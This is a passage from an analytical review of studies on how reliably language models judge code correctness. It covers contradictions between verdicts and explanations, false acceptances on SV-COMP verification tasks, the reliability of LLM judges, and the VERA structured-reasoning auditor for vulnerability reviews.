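Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. The reason was an alleged logic error in 48% of them, often without an input that would demonstrate it. It was a requirement that the task didn't contain in 14%, an alleged boundary mistake in 13%, and a misreading of the specification in 12%. So in a typical false rejection, the explanation supports the verdict and both are wrong. Jin and Chen treat all the reference solutions as correct, however, and on MBPP a few of the rejections and their explanations may be right.

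### Which way the contradictions go

In Jin and Chen's consistency check, GPT-4o labeled each pair of verdict and explanation consistent, contradictory or unclear. With 700 tasks, two versions of each and two prompts that ask for explanations, each model produced about

$$700 \times 2 \times 2 = 2{,}800$$

answers. GPT-4o had 61 contradictions, which is $61 / 2{,}800 \approx 2.2\%$. The direction varied sharply between models. Of GPT-4o's contradictions, 93% were contradictory rejections. Gemini's were 88% contradictory acceptances, Llama's 73% and Mistral's 72%. Claude's were more evenly split.

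The last two columns of the next table are estimates from the paper's error rates for the same two prompts.

| Model | Contradictions | Share of 2,800 answers | Contradictory acceptances | All programs accepted | Buggy programs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 2.2% | 4 | about 350 | about 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 5.3% | 129 | about 1,090 | about 137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 3.5% | 72 | about 215 | about 47 |
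| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 5.6% | 114 | about 775 | about 120 |

GPT-4o accepted far fewer programs than Gemini, so it had fewer chances to contradict an acceptance, but it also contradicted a smaller share of its acceptances. The explanation argued against the verdict in about 1% of GPT-4o's acceptances, 12% of Gemini's, 15% of Mistral's and 33% of Llama's. Llama contradicted itself in a smaller share of all its answers than Gemini did because it rarely accepted a program, but its acceptances are much less trustworthy.

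The counts don't separate correct programs from buggy ones, so some of the contradictory acceptances may involve invented faults. Llama accepted only about 47 buggy programs with these prompts but produced about 72 contradictory acceptances, so in at least 25 of them it must have described a fault in a program that the benchmark considers correct.

For Gemini and Mistral, the figures allow a wider range for the number of contradictory acceptances that involve buggy programs. All 129 of Gemini's could, but then its explanations would have contradicted its verdict on nearly every buggy program it accepted. About seven in eight of the programs it accepted were correct, so if the contradictions were spread evenly over accepted programs, only about 16 would involve a buggy one. The true number probably lies between these values, since buggy code should be easier for a model to criticize.

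The longest prompt creates another problem because it asks for no explanation after a "yes". Gemini gave 185 contradictory or unclear answers with the explanation prompt and 128 with the longest prompt, a drop that Jin and Chen describe as greater self-consistency on HumanEval and MBPP. But most of Gemini's contradictions occurred when it accepted code, so some may have disappeared only because it stopped explaining its answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself mainly when rejecting code, and its count rose from 24 to 39. The same instruction could have caused both changes without affecting how well either model reasoned.

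GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the models under test, and it had the fewest contradictions of the four models in the table. Its use of the "unclear" label is a stronger reason to suspect bias. It labeled 166 of Gemini's 313 inconsistent answers unclear and the other 147 contradictions, but labeled only two of its own 63 unclear and the other 61 contradictions. GPT-4o's explanations may be clearer than Gemini's, or GPT-4o may be better at interpreting its own style of writing. Labels from an unrelated model would help settle this.

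### Whether the explanation names the right bug

Jin and Chen also ran a fault-awareness test to check whether the explanations describe the actual bug. They gave GPT-4o the model's verdict and explanation, the type of bug (such as missing logic or a misused operator), and the symptom, which is what goes wrong when the program runs. For both the type and the symptom, GPT-4o judged whether the explanation matched it, contradicted it, left it out or was too vague to classify.

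When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the bug type in only 38% to 75%. They matched the type most often for missing logic, at 81%. For excess logic, 55% of explanations gave the wrong type.

An example in the paper suggests that models may understand why code fails even when their answer for the bug type is marked wrong. A function should count the digits of a number, but its loop runs while `n != 12`. The model wrote that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0 and that this condition stops it too early, which identifies both the faulty condition and the right value. Jin and Chen still count the bug type as wrong, because the model described digit-counting logic as missing and the benchmark classifies the bug as a misused value.

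They count the symptom the model described, incorrect output, as right, but the description is partly wrong. If each pass through the loop drops the last digit, as the answer implies, then 12345 shrinks to 12 in three passes and the function returns 3 instead of 5. The model said the same thing happens with 11223305 and 4123459, but neither number ever becomes 12. Both shrink to 0 and stay there, so the function never returns.

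So an explanation that would lead a developer to the faulty line can score poorly on bug type, and one that misdescribes what the program does can score well on symptom. Incorrect output is also a very easy symptom to match, since most bugs cause it.

For contradictory acceptance, the more important limit is that the published match rates cover only programs that the models rejected. The grader compared explanations with the known bug, which the consistency test does not do. The same rates for accepted buggy programs would show how often a model described the real bug and still accepted the program.

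### Newer models reviewing real patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides this count for much newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django, a web framework. All the patches passed the benchmark's standard tests. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly by using stricter tests and then rechecking every label. The 90 patches cover 68 issues, so most issues have only one patch and the design isn't fully paired.

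The reviewers worked under more realistic conditions than the models in Jin and Chen's experiment because they could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. This produced 810 reviews, each with a verdict and written feedback.

The errors were in the opposite direction from those Jin and Chen reported. Depending on the model and effort, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct ones. The choice of patches and the prompt probably explain much of this. The wrong patches had already passed one set of tests, so their faults were subtle, and the prompt told the reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

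Models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews. In 111 of these (38%), the model named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it named part of the defect. It raised no concern at all in only 106. Models also named the defect in 146 reviews that rejected a wrong patch, so they accepted the patch in 43% of the 257 reviews where they fully described the defect. Haiku at high effort described the defect in 16 of its 28 false acceptances.

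These rates are far higher than Jin and Chen's, but many of the acceptances may be reasonable. The stricter tests derive from the official fix and can require behavior that the issue never mentions. A reviewer might report that a patch lacks this behavior and correctly conclude that the issue doesn't require it. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue required the tested behavior for each of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the issue clearly did for only 6 and didn't for 32. Another 14 were unclear, and 3 had no failing test to assess.

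Across all models and effort levels, only 17 of the 290 false acceptances involved one of those six patches, while 188 involved the 32 patches where the issue didn't require the behavior. So by this coding, the model described a clear violation of the issue and still passed the patch in at most 17 of the 111 acceptances that named the defect. The unclear patches account for 70 acceptances, some of which may also be real contradictions. Language models from the same family as the reviewers coded all the feedback, and no human validated the coding.

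The labels for correct patches are also debatable. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the coders judged that 24 reported a real defect. In 18 of those, the official fix had the same defect, and in five the defect was outside what the issue asked for. The false rejections in Jin and Chen's study mostly cited logic errors or requirements that the benchmark doesn't include.

More effort reduced false acceptances for all three models (from 67% to 45% for Opus), with little change in false rejections. The share of wrong patches that Opus rejected while naming the defect rose from 22% to 40%. Since the models had often described the defect even when they accepted the patch, Shen and colleagues suggest that effort may partly change whether a model decides a defect matters, instead of helping it find more defects, but their coding can't separate the two effects.

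## Programs whose correctness was settled by verification tools

Many of the false acceptances that Shen and colleagues counted are disputable because it is unclear whether the issue required the behavior that the patch lacked. The C programs that Bayer and colleagues used leave much less room for dispute, because each prompt defines one property exactly and the model only has to decide whether the program has it.

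The 500 tasks come from SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for tools that try to prove or refute properties of programs. Each of these five properties has 100 tasks, and it holds in half of them:

- Memory safety: the program never frees or dereferences an invalid pointer and never loses track of memory it has allocated.
- No overflow: no operation on signed integers gives a result outside the range of its type.
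- Termination: every execution reaches the end of the program.
- Reachability: no execution calls a designated error function.
- No data race: if several threads access the same memory location at once and at least one writes to it, all the accesses are atomic.

### Why these labels are firmer than test results

A program that passes its tests may still fail on an input nobody tried, which is how some benchmarks in the earlier sections labeled faulty code correct. Tests are even weaker evidence about termination, because a program that is still running after an hour may be in an endless loop or just slow.

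An SV-COMP property must hold for every possible execution of a program, so a single execution that breaks it is enough to violate it. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* gives the properties as temporal logic formulas, where $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". The absence of overflow is $G\,\neg\text{overflow}$, and termination is $F\,\text{end}$.

One program in the benchmark shows how to prove a violation of this kind. It starts with arbitrary integers i and j and loops while both are positive. On each pass, it swaps their values if i is smaller than j, sets j to i if i is larger, and subtracts 1 from i if they are equal.

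From (4, 5), the pair becomes (5, 4), then (5, 5), then (4, 5) again. The loop reads no new input, so it repeats these steps forever. It runs forever from every pair of positive numbers except (1, 1). Both variables soon equal the larger starting value $m$, and if $m$ is at least 2, the pair then goes from $(m, m)$ to $(m-1, m)$ and back.

The labels are the expected results included with each competition task, not the direct output of a tool. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025), written by the competition's organizers, describes the 2025 evaluation of 62 verification tools, whose developers could inspect the results and challenge tasks they considered invalid. The scoring discourages guessing, since a tool earns 2 points for correctly confirming a property but loses 32 for confirming one that the program violates. To earn the point for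 finding a violation, a tool must also supply a witness, a machine-readable description of the failing execution that another tool can check. The rules don't require a witness for the claim that a program terminates, is memory safe or has no data races. The "violated" labels therefore have better support than many of the "holds" labels, and the count of false acceptances depends only on the "violated" ones.

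Verification tools can still be wrong. On a benchmark of neural-network code, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that 3% of all verdicts were incorrect, including a quarter of the definite verdicts from UAutomizer, one of the leading tools. A label is also useful only if the model and the tool are given the same question. Bayer and colleagues first tried about 1,000 regression tests for another verifier, CBMC, but had to cut them to 179. In some, the right answer depended on the compiler or version of C, and in others on command-line options that the models were not given.

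These labels are firm, but the programs are not very realistic. SV-COMP describes most of its categories as collections of rather "academic" or synthesized examples, and the median program in the sample has only 56 lines.

### Models miss violations far more often than they invent them

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over four runs. Bayer and colleagues ran these baselines without a separate reasoning mode, except for models that have one built in, such as DeepSeek R1. The prompt still asked every model for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

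| Model | Holds, all programs | Violated, all programs | Holds, 101–400 lines | Violated, 101–400 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 97.4 | 75.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 86.1 | 96.9 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.7 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 92.3 | 67.7 |
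| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.8 | 84.1 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 93.7 | 74.8 | 90.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 56.9 | 97.4 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 97.8 | 50.2 | 98.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 49.4 | 89.3 | 34.9 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 97.2 | 42.1 | 99.0 | 13.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 93.8 | 41.7 | 96.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5 | 38.7 | 96.4 | 16.1 |

Every model did better on programs where the property held. Model size explains little of the difference between models. GPT-OSS 20B found far more violations than Mistral Large 3, which has over 30 times as many parameters.

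A model that always answered OKAY would score 100% on programs where the property holds, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can confirm the property. Mistral Large 3 came close to always answering OKAY on the longer programs, accepting 98.5% of the correct ones and nearly 87.5% of the buggy ones. The longer group contains only about 50 buggy programs, but *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) also found that scores fell with program length on the competition's 2,328 termination tasks, though it treats length only as a rough proxy for complexity.

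Qwen3-32B found 77.8% of violations with its reasoning mode on and 56.9% with it off, but its score on correct programs barely changed. The baseline rates may therefore overstate how often models miss violations when they can reason at length first.

These models tended to accept programs, whereas Jin and Chen found that models rejected much of the correct code in short Python tasks. Differences in the prompts probably contribute to the contrast, since Jin and Chen's models could reject a program for any supposed departure from a plain-language description, not just for violating one specific property.

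### How the models missed violations

Bayer and colleagues analyzed the errors from one of the four runs. They found 1,069 false acceptances (about 31% of the answers on buggy programs) and 148 false rejections (about 4% of the answers on correct programs). Claude Opus 4.7 put each false acceptance into one of five categories.

| Category | Memory safety | Overflow | Termination | Reachability | Data race | All properties |
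| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed edge case | 186 | 85 | 9 | 88 | 106 | 474 (44%) |
| Identified but dismissed | 77 | 68 | 25 | 50 | 72 | 292 (27%) |
| Incorrect reasoning | 8 | 57 | 36 | 79 | 27 | 207 (19%) |
| "For all" confused with "for some" | 1 | 4 | 66 | 13 | 0 | 84 (8%) |
| Superficial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 12 (1%) |
| All false acceptances | 273 | 214 | 136 | 241 | 205 | 1,069 |

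Each property has 50 buggy programs, so the 14 models gave about 700 answers per property. The models identified the fault but dismissed it in about 11% of answers for memory safety, 10% for data races and for overflow, 7% for reachability and 4% for termination.

Bayer and colleagues write that dismissal is especially common for memory safety and data races, and that models often appeal to how the program would behave in practice. But dismissals make up a larger share of false acceptances for overflow (32%) than for memory safety (28%).

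Devstral's answer about the one-byte overrun is an example of such an appeal. It describes the size as "slightly larger" than the structure, follows this with an excuse beginning "but since", and concludes, "This is acceptable." Ignoring overruns that won't cause a crash might be a sensible way to prioritize bugs, but the question was only about memory safety.

Mistral Large 3's answer about the unsigned loop similarly describes the wraparound and then dismisses it. It says, "However, this is not a problem for termination", and mistakenly argues that the value must reach zero. A developer who stopped reading either answer before the "but" or "however" would have a useful warning.

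The explanations in the other categories are usually less helpful. In one reachability task, a function returns immediately if its argument is below 3. Otherwise it calls itself with the argument reduced by one, and the next line calls the error function. The program starts with 4, so the function is called with 4, 3 and then 2. The call with 2 returns immediately, and the call with 3 then continues to the error line. Ministral 3 8B wrote that the recursion ends naturally and that the program never reaches the error label. This explanation agrees with the verdict and gives the developer no hint of the bug.

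Seven of the 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the loop that swaps i and j. Claude argued that i keeps decreasing and must eventually reach zero. Each cycle does lower i by one, but the next swap raises it again. Claude described part of the mechanism correctly but missed the fault, which is a different mistake from finding a fault and dismissing it.

The 27% figure mainly reflects the weaker models. Judging by average scores, the six models that found the fewest violations account for about three quarters of all false acceptances, and Claude Opus 4.7 for only about 20 of them. Bayer and colleagues don't break the categories down by model, so their results don't show whether stronger models dismiss a larger or smaller share of the faults they miss.

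### Confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate"

One termination task contains a loop that continues as long as a function returns 0, and the function may return 0 or 1 each time. Mistral Large 3 answered that the loop will terminate because the function can return 1 at any point.

The reason is true, but it doesn't support the verdict. If $e$ stands for an execution of the program, the model has shown that

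$$\exists e:\ \text{ends}(e),$$

while termination requires

$$\forall e:\ \text{ends}(e).$$

The program violates the property because the function could return 0 every time. That a different execution ends doesn't change this.

A model that treats one successful execution as proof that all of them succeed can describe a failure correctly and still accept the program. For example, it might correctly write that the loop would run forever if the function always returned 0 and that the function can return 1 at any time, then wrongly conclude that the program always terminates.

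In the prompt, the function's returned value is arbitrary and every execution path must reach the end. The model's answer would be reasonable if the function instead returned 1 with a fixed probability $p$ on every call. The chance that the loop is still running after $n$ passes would then be $(1-p)^n$, which approaches zero, and many programmers would accept such a loop in practice.

Claude Opus 4.7 found this confusion in 66 of the 136 false acceptances on termination tasks, but in 18 of the other 933. Some of these answers may describe the failing execution, as in the example above, and others may mention only one that succeeds. If all 84 described the failure, they and the 292 answers that dismissed a fault would make up 35% of all false acceptances and about 11% of the answers on buggy programs.

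### How reliable the categories are

Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models under test. This probably had little effect on the totals because so few of the false acceptances were its own. A more serious problem is that Bayer and colleagues report no measure of how often the judge agreed with a human. They reviewed some responses by hand but relied on the judge to classify the full set.

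The judge also had to choose a single category for each answer, even when several could apply. For example, Mistral's answer about the unsigned loop dismisses the wraparound with false arithmetic, so it could count as either a dismissed fault or incorrect reasoning.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much the order of tests can affect the size of a similar category for math problems. The category covers answers in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 checked for each type of failure separately and found evidence of more than one type in half of the failed answers. A fixed order of tests then determined which label each answer received. Depending on the order, the category's share of failures ranged from 26% to 76%.

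Beesetty also asked native speakers of eleven languages to judge 179 answers. They agreed with the model almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but hardly at all on whether the failure belonged to this category (0.09). A second group of speakers agreed with the first fairly well on the category (0.66), so it was not too vague to judge consistently. When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the humans, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, which means the original prompt had caused most of the disagreement.

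With that prompt, the model assigned the category 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Much of the excess came from two problems whose translations were faulty, and without them the factor was 1.17. If the judge of the C programs overcounted by similar factors, the count of dismissed faults would fall from 292 to between about 160 and 250. This is only an illustration, because the tasks and prompts are different and the judge may also have undercounted.

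Other failure categories have similar problems. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two LLM judges agreed on 71% of 600 outputs. Their agreement was 90% for outputs with no failure but zero for a category in which an early error spreads through the rest of the reasoning. Such labels are least reliable when the judge has to notice something subtle, and whether a model identified a bug before dismissing it is often subtle. The 27% figure is therefore good evidence that dismissed faults are common among these models' false acceptances, but a poor basis for precise comparisons.

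Bayer and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 traces from a symbolic execution tool, which explores a program's paths while treating its inputs as unknowns. With reasoning turned on, this training raised violation detection from 49.4% to 67.3%. The researchers didn't repeat the failure analysis afterward, so it is unclear whether the trained model dismisses fewer faults or notices more of them.

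### Checking the reason for a verdict with a tool

When the question is whether a program terminates, a verification tool can check some of a model's reasons without an LLM judge. Sultan and colleagues required the model to support every verdict that a program may run forever with a witness, which is a graph with a cycle that describes an endless execution. UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow that execution.

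With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 detected non-terminating programs with an F1 score of 0.97, but only 41% of its correct verdicts came with a valid witness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.96 and nearly the same share of valid witnesses. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the right format, so formatting was not the main problem.

A failed witness doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the bug, because describing an execution in this form is much harder than explaining it in words. Sultan and colleagues therefore tried a simpler format on 40 short programs, in which the model writes a logical condition for the inputs that cause an endless loop. For the loop that swaps i and j, the correct condition is

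$$i > 0 \land j > 0 \land (i > 1 \lor j > 1).$$

A theorem prover checks whether the model's condition is equivalent to one that a person wrote. An answer of "$i = 4$ and $j = 5$" would count as wrong, even though it identifies a real failure, because it omits the other failing inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition in 87% of attempts and a valid graph for the same programs in 80%. On 40 harder programs involving products and squares, it gave the exact condition in 77%.

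Witness validation applies only when the model reports that a program may not terminate. If a model describes an endless loop and then answers that the program terminates, it supplies no witness for the validator to check.

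## Reasoning written as a structured record and checked by program

Sultan and colleagues could check a model's reasoning by program only when the model reported an endless loop. Hu and colleagues extended such checks to every verdict in security reviews, including "safe". Their system, VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), has the model fill in a record with fixed fields, then compares the fields with the code and with each other. One of its eight stages looks for conflicts between the reasoning and the verdict and flags about six in ten records. This rate is far higher than those found in free-form explanations, but the flagged conflicts include much more than contradictory acceptance.

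### What two experts found in free-form explanations

Hu and colleagues first had two security experts read the ordinary explanations that four models gave when judging 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from SVEN. The vulnerable version in each pair contains a use-after-free. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Right flaw type named | Both versions called vulnerable | Vague claims about unseen code |
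| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 16 | 44 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 13 | 33 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 13 | 42 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46 | 3 | 58 | 22 |

The experts checked the verdict, the flaw type, the accuracy of any outside facts the model cited, and whether its reasoning relied on the code it was given. They did not count contradictions, so the audit doesn't show how often models describe a bug and then accept the code.

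Some of the paper's claims about the audit don't match its table. According to the text, models called both versions vulnerable in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%. The text also gives the share of cited outside facts that were wrong as 55% to 61%. The table has only one such figure, 61% for Sonnet 5, because the other models almost never cited outside facts.

The headline figure of about 60% for fabricated or unverifiable claims isn't in the table either. Sonnet 5 cited outside facts in 44% of its responses and made vague claims in 34%. Even if these never overlapped, only about

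$$0.44 \times 0.61 + 0.34 \approx 61\%$$

of its responses would have either problem, and for the other models the figure would be at most 28%. The headline may include errors that the table leaves out, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

One of the paper's examples of a wrong outside fact is also doubtful. Sonnet 5 called both versions of the Linux function `kvm_ioctl_create_device` vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974, a publicly listed vulnerability. The paper describes it as a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. But according to NVD's *CVE-2019-6974 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, faulty reference counting in that function leads to a use-after-free. So the citation was right for the vulnerable version and wrong only for the patched one. Sonnet 5 may have recalled the bug instead of finding it in the code, which would explain why it missed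 the fix.

### What the model writes in the record

VERA defines memory flaws through three states. A piece of memory is NULL before the program allocates it, ALLOC while it is in use, and FREED after the program releases it. The main definitions are then short:

- Use-after-free: the program accesses memory in the state FREED.
- Double free: the program releases memory that is already FREED.
- Memory leak: the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still ALLOC.

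The experiments also cover null dereferences and resources, such as open files, that a program never releases.

The record has four blocks. In the scope block, the model lists the relevant variables, their initial states and the operations on them. In the trace block, it lists the possible execution paths and the state changes along each. In the property assessment, it marks whether the code has each type of flaw and explains why. The conclusion contains the verdict.

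For the cache function whose outdated comment misled a model, the record lists the entry as allocated, then freed by the helper function, then accessed. The model marks a use-after-free as present and concludes that the code is vulnerable. VERA can detect that the helper contains no call that frees memory, and that the scope block omits the real calls to `free`. The verdict still follows from the trace, so the record is consistent even though its account of the bug is wrong.

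### The eight types of failure

The table lists the failure types and the share of records that VERA flagged for each in its main comparison.

| Failure | What is wrong in the record | Checked by | Records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope error | A variable or operation is missing or invented, or an initial state is wrong | Program | 59% |
| External assumption | The model treats a guess about unseen code as fact | LLM | Not reported |
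| State transition error | An operation doesn't cause the stated change, or the order is wrong | Program | 42% |
| Alias error | Two pointers to the same memory have different states | LLM | Not reported |
| Incomplete trace | The trace omits an operation on a variable it follows | Program | 26% |
| Fabricated path | A step belongs to a path that the model never declared | Program | 17% |
| Reliance on dead code | A step takes place in code that can never run | Program | 0% |
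| Verdict inconsistency | The reasoning and the verdict conflict | Program and LLM | 65% |

Hu and colleagues left external assumptions and alias errors out of the main comparison because VERA didn't detect them reliably. When the researchers inserted unsupported assumptions into records, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 caught 20% to 55% of them, depending on the flaw type. Mistral Large 3 caught at least 90%.

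This gap matters because a model can use such an assumption to dismiss a real fault. In the hand audit, Sonnet 5 accepted the kernel function `disk_seqf_stop` because "the stop callback is always called with a valid seqf", which it called an accepted convention. If a model excuses a fault this way and then consistently marks the flaw as absent, the record may not conflict with the verdict, so the check for external assumptions would have to catch the error.

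### How VERA tests whether the verdict follows

The verdict stage makes three comparisons:

- Claim check: for every flaw marked as present, the trace must contain the steps that define it. A use-after-free, for example, needs an access after the state FREED.
- Rationale check: an LLM compares the model's written reasons in the property assessment with the trace.
- Conclusion check: a program compares the verdict with the property assessment.

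If $v_k$ is true when the model marks flaw type $k$ as present, the conclusion check requires

$$\text{verdict is "vulnerable"} \iff v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n.$$

Of the individual checks, Hu and colleagues describe only the conclusion check as deterministic, though a program could also do the claim check. Elsewhere they call the entire verdict stage deterministic and give a single set of results for all three judge models, so the rationale check may have played no part in those results.

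These comparisons can flag quite different mistakes:

| Trace contains a fault | Property assessment | Verdict | Check that should catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Flaw present | Safe | Conclusion |
| Yes | Flaw absent | Safe | Rationale |
| No | Flaw present | Vulnerable | Claim |
| No | Flaw absent | Vulnerable | Conclusion |

Only the records with a "safe" verdict can be contradictory acceptances. A program can easily catch the most direct version, in which the model traces a fault, marks it as present and still concludes that the code is safe. If the model traces the fault but marks it as absent, only the LLM comparison checks for the mismatch.

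### A null pointer that the code never uses

The paper's main example of a verdict inconsistency is Sonnet 5's record for `disk_seqf_stop`, the same function as in the hand audit. The model's trace sets the pointer `iter` to NULL and dereferences it in the next step. The model then marked the null-dereference property as satisfied, meaning that the code is safe from null dereferences. VERA flagged the contradiction, but a free-form LLM judge found no error and wrote that the analysis "correctly describes the bug".

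The relevant part of the function is short:

```
if (iter) {
    class_dev_iter_exit(iter);
    kfree(iter);
}
```

The code uses `iter` only when it isn't NULL, so the null dereference in the trace can't happen. *block* (Nossum, 2016), the patch that fixed the function, describes a different bug. A first read allocates memory and stores its address in `seqf->private`. When the read ends, `disk_seqf_stop` frees the memory but leaves the address in place. If the allocation for a second read fails, the kernel still calls `disk_seqf_stop`. Because the old address isn't NULL, the function uses memory it has already freed. The patch clears the stored address after freeing the memory. NVD's *CVE-2016-7910 Detail* also classifies the flaw as a use-after-free. Sonnet 5's assumption that `seqf` is valid doesn't rule out this bug, because a valid `seqf` can still contain the outdated address.

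So the model's trace wrongly described a null dereference, which its property assessment then correctly denied. There may not even be a contradiction, because the two steps are compatible if the NULL step belongs to the path where the `if` condition fails and the dereference belongs to the path where it holds. The paper doesn't print the path labels for these steps.

The paper also does not make clear how VERA caught this. Hu and colleagues call the detection mechanical, but the claim check, as they describe it, covers only flaws marked as present, and the conclusion check does not use the trace. Either the LLM comparison caught the mismatch or the program has a rule that the paper leaves out. The contrast with the free-form judge is uncertain too. The paper presents the judge as rating the same record, but in the experimental setup that judge read free-form explanations. If it read an explanation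 here instead of the record, it may never have seen the conflicting steps.

### Failure rates and planted errors

For the main experiment, Hu and colleagues collected 851 vulnerable-patched pairs of C and C++ functions and asked six models for records. About 9,300 of 9,800 attempts produced a usable record. Most of the failures came from Nemotron 3 Nano, whose records were unreadable a quarter of the time.

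The verdict stage failed in 69% of records from GLM 5.3 Flash, 67% from Qwen 3.8 27B, 66% from Sonnet 5, 54% from Llama 4 Maverick, 51% from Nemotron and 50% from Gemma. The average, weighted by the number of usable records, is about 60%. The paper's comparison with LLM judges gives 65%, and its breakdown by code type gives 61% for vulnerable code and 62% for safe code.

The stage failed in 64% of records with a correct verdict and 59% of those with a wrong one, so it doesn't help a developer tell which verdicts to trust. Discarding every record that failed would remove a slightly larger share of the correct verdicts than of the wrong ones.

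To test this stage on known errors, the researchers used a program to alter records from Sonnet 5, choosing records without errors where possible. For the verdict stage, they flipped the verdict either alone or together with the property assessment. VERA caught every flip, and it wrongly attributed at most 2% of the errors planted elsewhere to the verdict stage. This is strong evidence that VERA can find explicit conflicts between fields, as it was built to do. It doesn't show that the conflicts it flags in unaltered records are errors about the code.

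LLM judges also caught most of the flips when they read the same altered records. GPT-4.1 caught 86% to 100%, Mistral Large 3 89% to 100%, and DeepSeek-V3 75% to 94%, depending on the flaw type. Once the reasoning is in a record, a program therefore has only a small advantage over an LLM for this type of failure.

With free-form explanations, the same three judges flagged no verdict inconsistencies when given a general prompt. With a prompt that listed all eight failure types, their rates were 0%, 2% and 5%, close to the 2% to 6% that Jin and Chen found. The judges flagged incomplete traces in 76% to 97% of explanations with the same prompt, so they weren't generally lenient.

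The judges and VERA assessed different texts, so the difference between 0–5% and 65% doesn't show that the judges missed most of the contradictions. The free-form explanations may have contained few. The same problem affects the paper's claim that LLM judges miss 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA finds. That claim is also based on the assumption that every error VERA flags is genuine. To determine whether the judges missed many contradictions, experts would have to count the contradictions in a sample of the free-form explanations.

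### Why 65% is not the rate of contradictory acceptance

The verdict stage fails when a model rejects code without support in the trace, which seems to happen often. All six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, and failures at the verdict stage were the most common there, at 82%. All six also missed the same 37 vulnerabilities. Hu and colleagues don't break down the failures by check or by direction, so the share of contradictory acceptances could be small or substantial.

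The failures also seem to depend on the shape of the code more than on whether it has a flaw. If the stage failed independently on the vulnerable and patched versions of a function, both would fail in about

$$0.61 \times 0.62 \approx 38\%$$

of pairs. The actual figure is 50% according to the paper's table and 57% according to its text. Failures were also more common in functions with many null checks. Each null check creates one path on which a pointer is NULL and another on which the program can use it. A model that writes both paths into one list of steps can easily put a NULL next to a dereference, as may have happened with `disk_seqf_stop`. Some of the mismatches may therefore be mistakes in filling in the record that the model wouldn't make in ordinary prose.

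Other experiments support the idea that a required format can interfere with reasoning, although they measure accuracy rather than contradictions. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) had models answer difficult math problems in JSON, with fields for the approach, the steps and the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 89% to 53%, largely because it ran out of space, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. Haiku scored 81% when it had to cover the same points in prose.

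Researchers disagree on whether requesting a format or enforcing it is what lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the loss to the request and finds that recent closed models largely avoid it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), requesting JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, but forcing Llama 3.1 8B to produce valid JSON lowered its accuracy by 25 points. VERA probably requests its format without enforcing it, since Nemotron would otherwise have produced far fewer unreadable records.

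A small test by Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, is closer to VERA's task. When DeepSeek's chat model reasoned step by step, it judged both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. With facts from a static analyzer it got 11 pairs right, but when it had to work through those facts as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6. The checklist also led it to call more functions safe, so the form of the reasoning can change the verdict.

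Liu and Gao also checked free-form reasoning about 135 Python programs. None of the 337 claims about program structure, such as which branch the program takes, was wrong. In VERA's records, the scope block alone failed 59% of the time. Much of this difference must come from the tasks, because the Python programs were complete, while the C functions often called code that the model wasn't given. But we would also expect a difference if models make errors in a detailed record that they don't make in prose.

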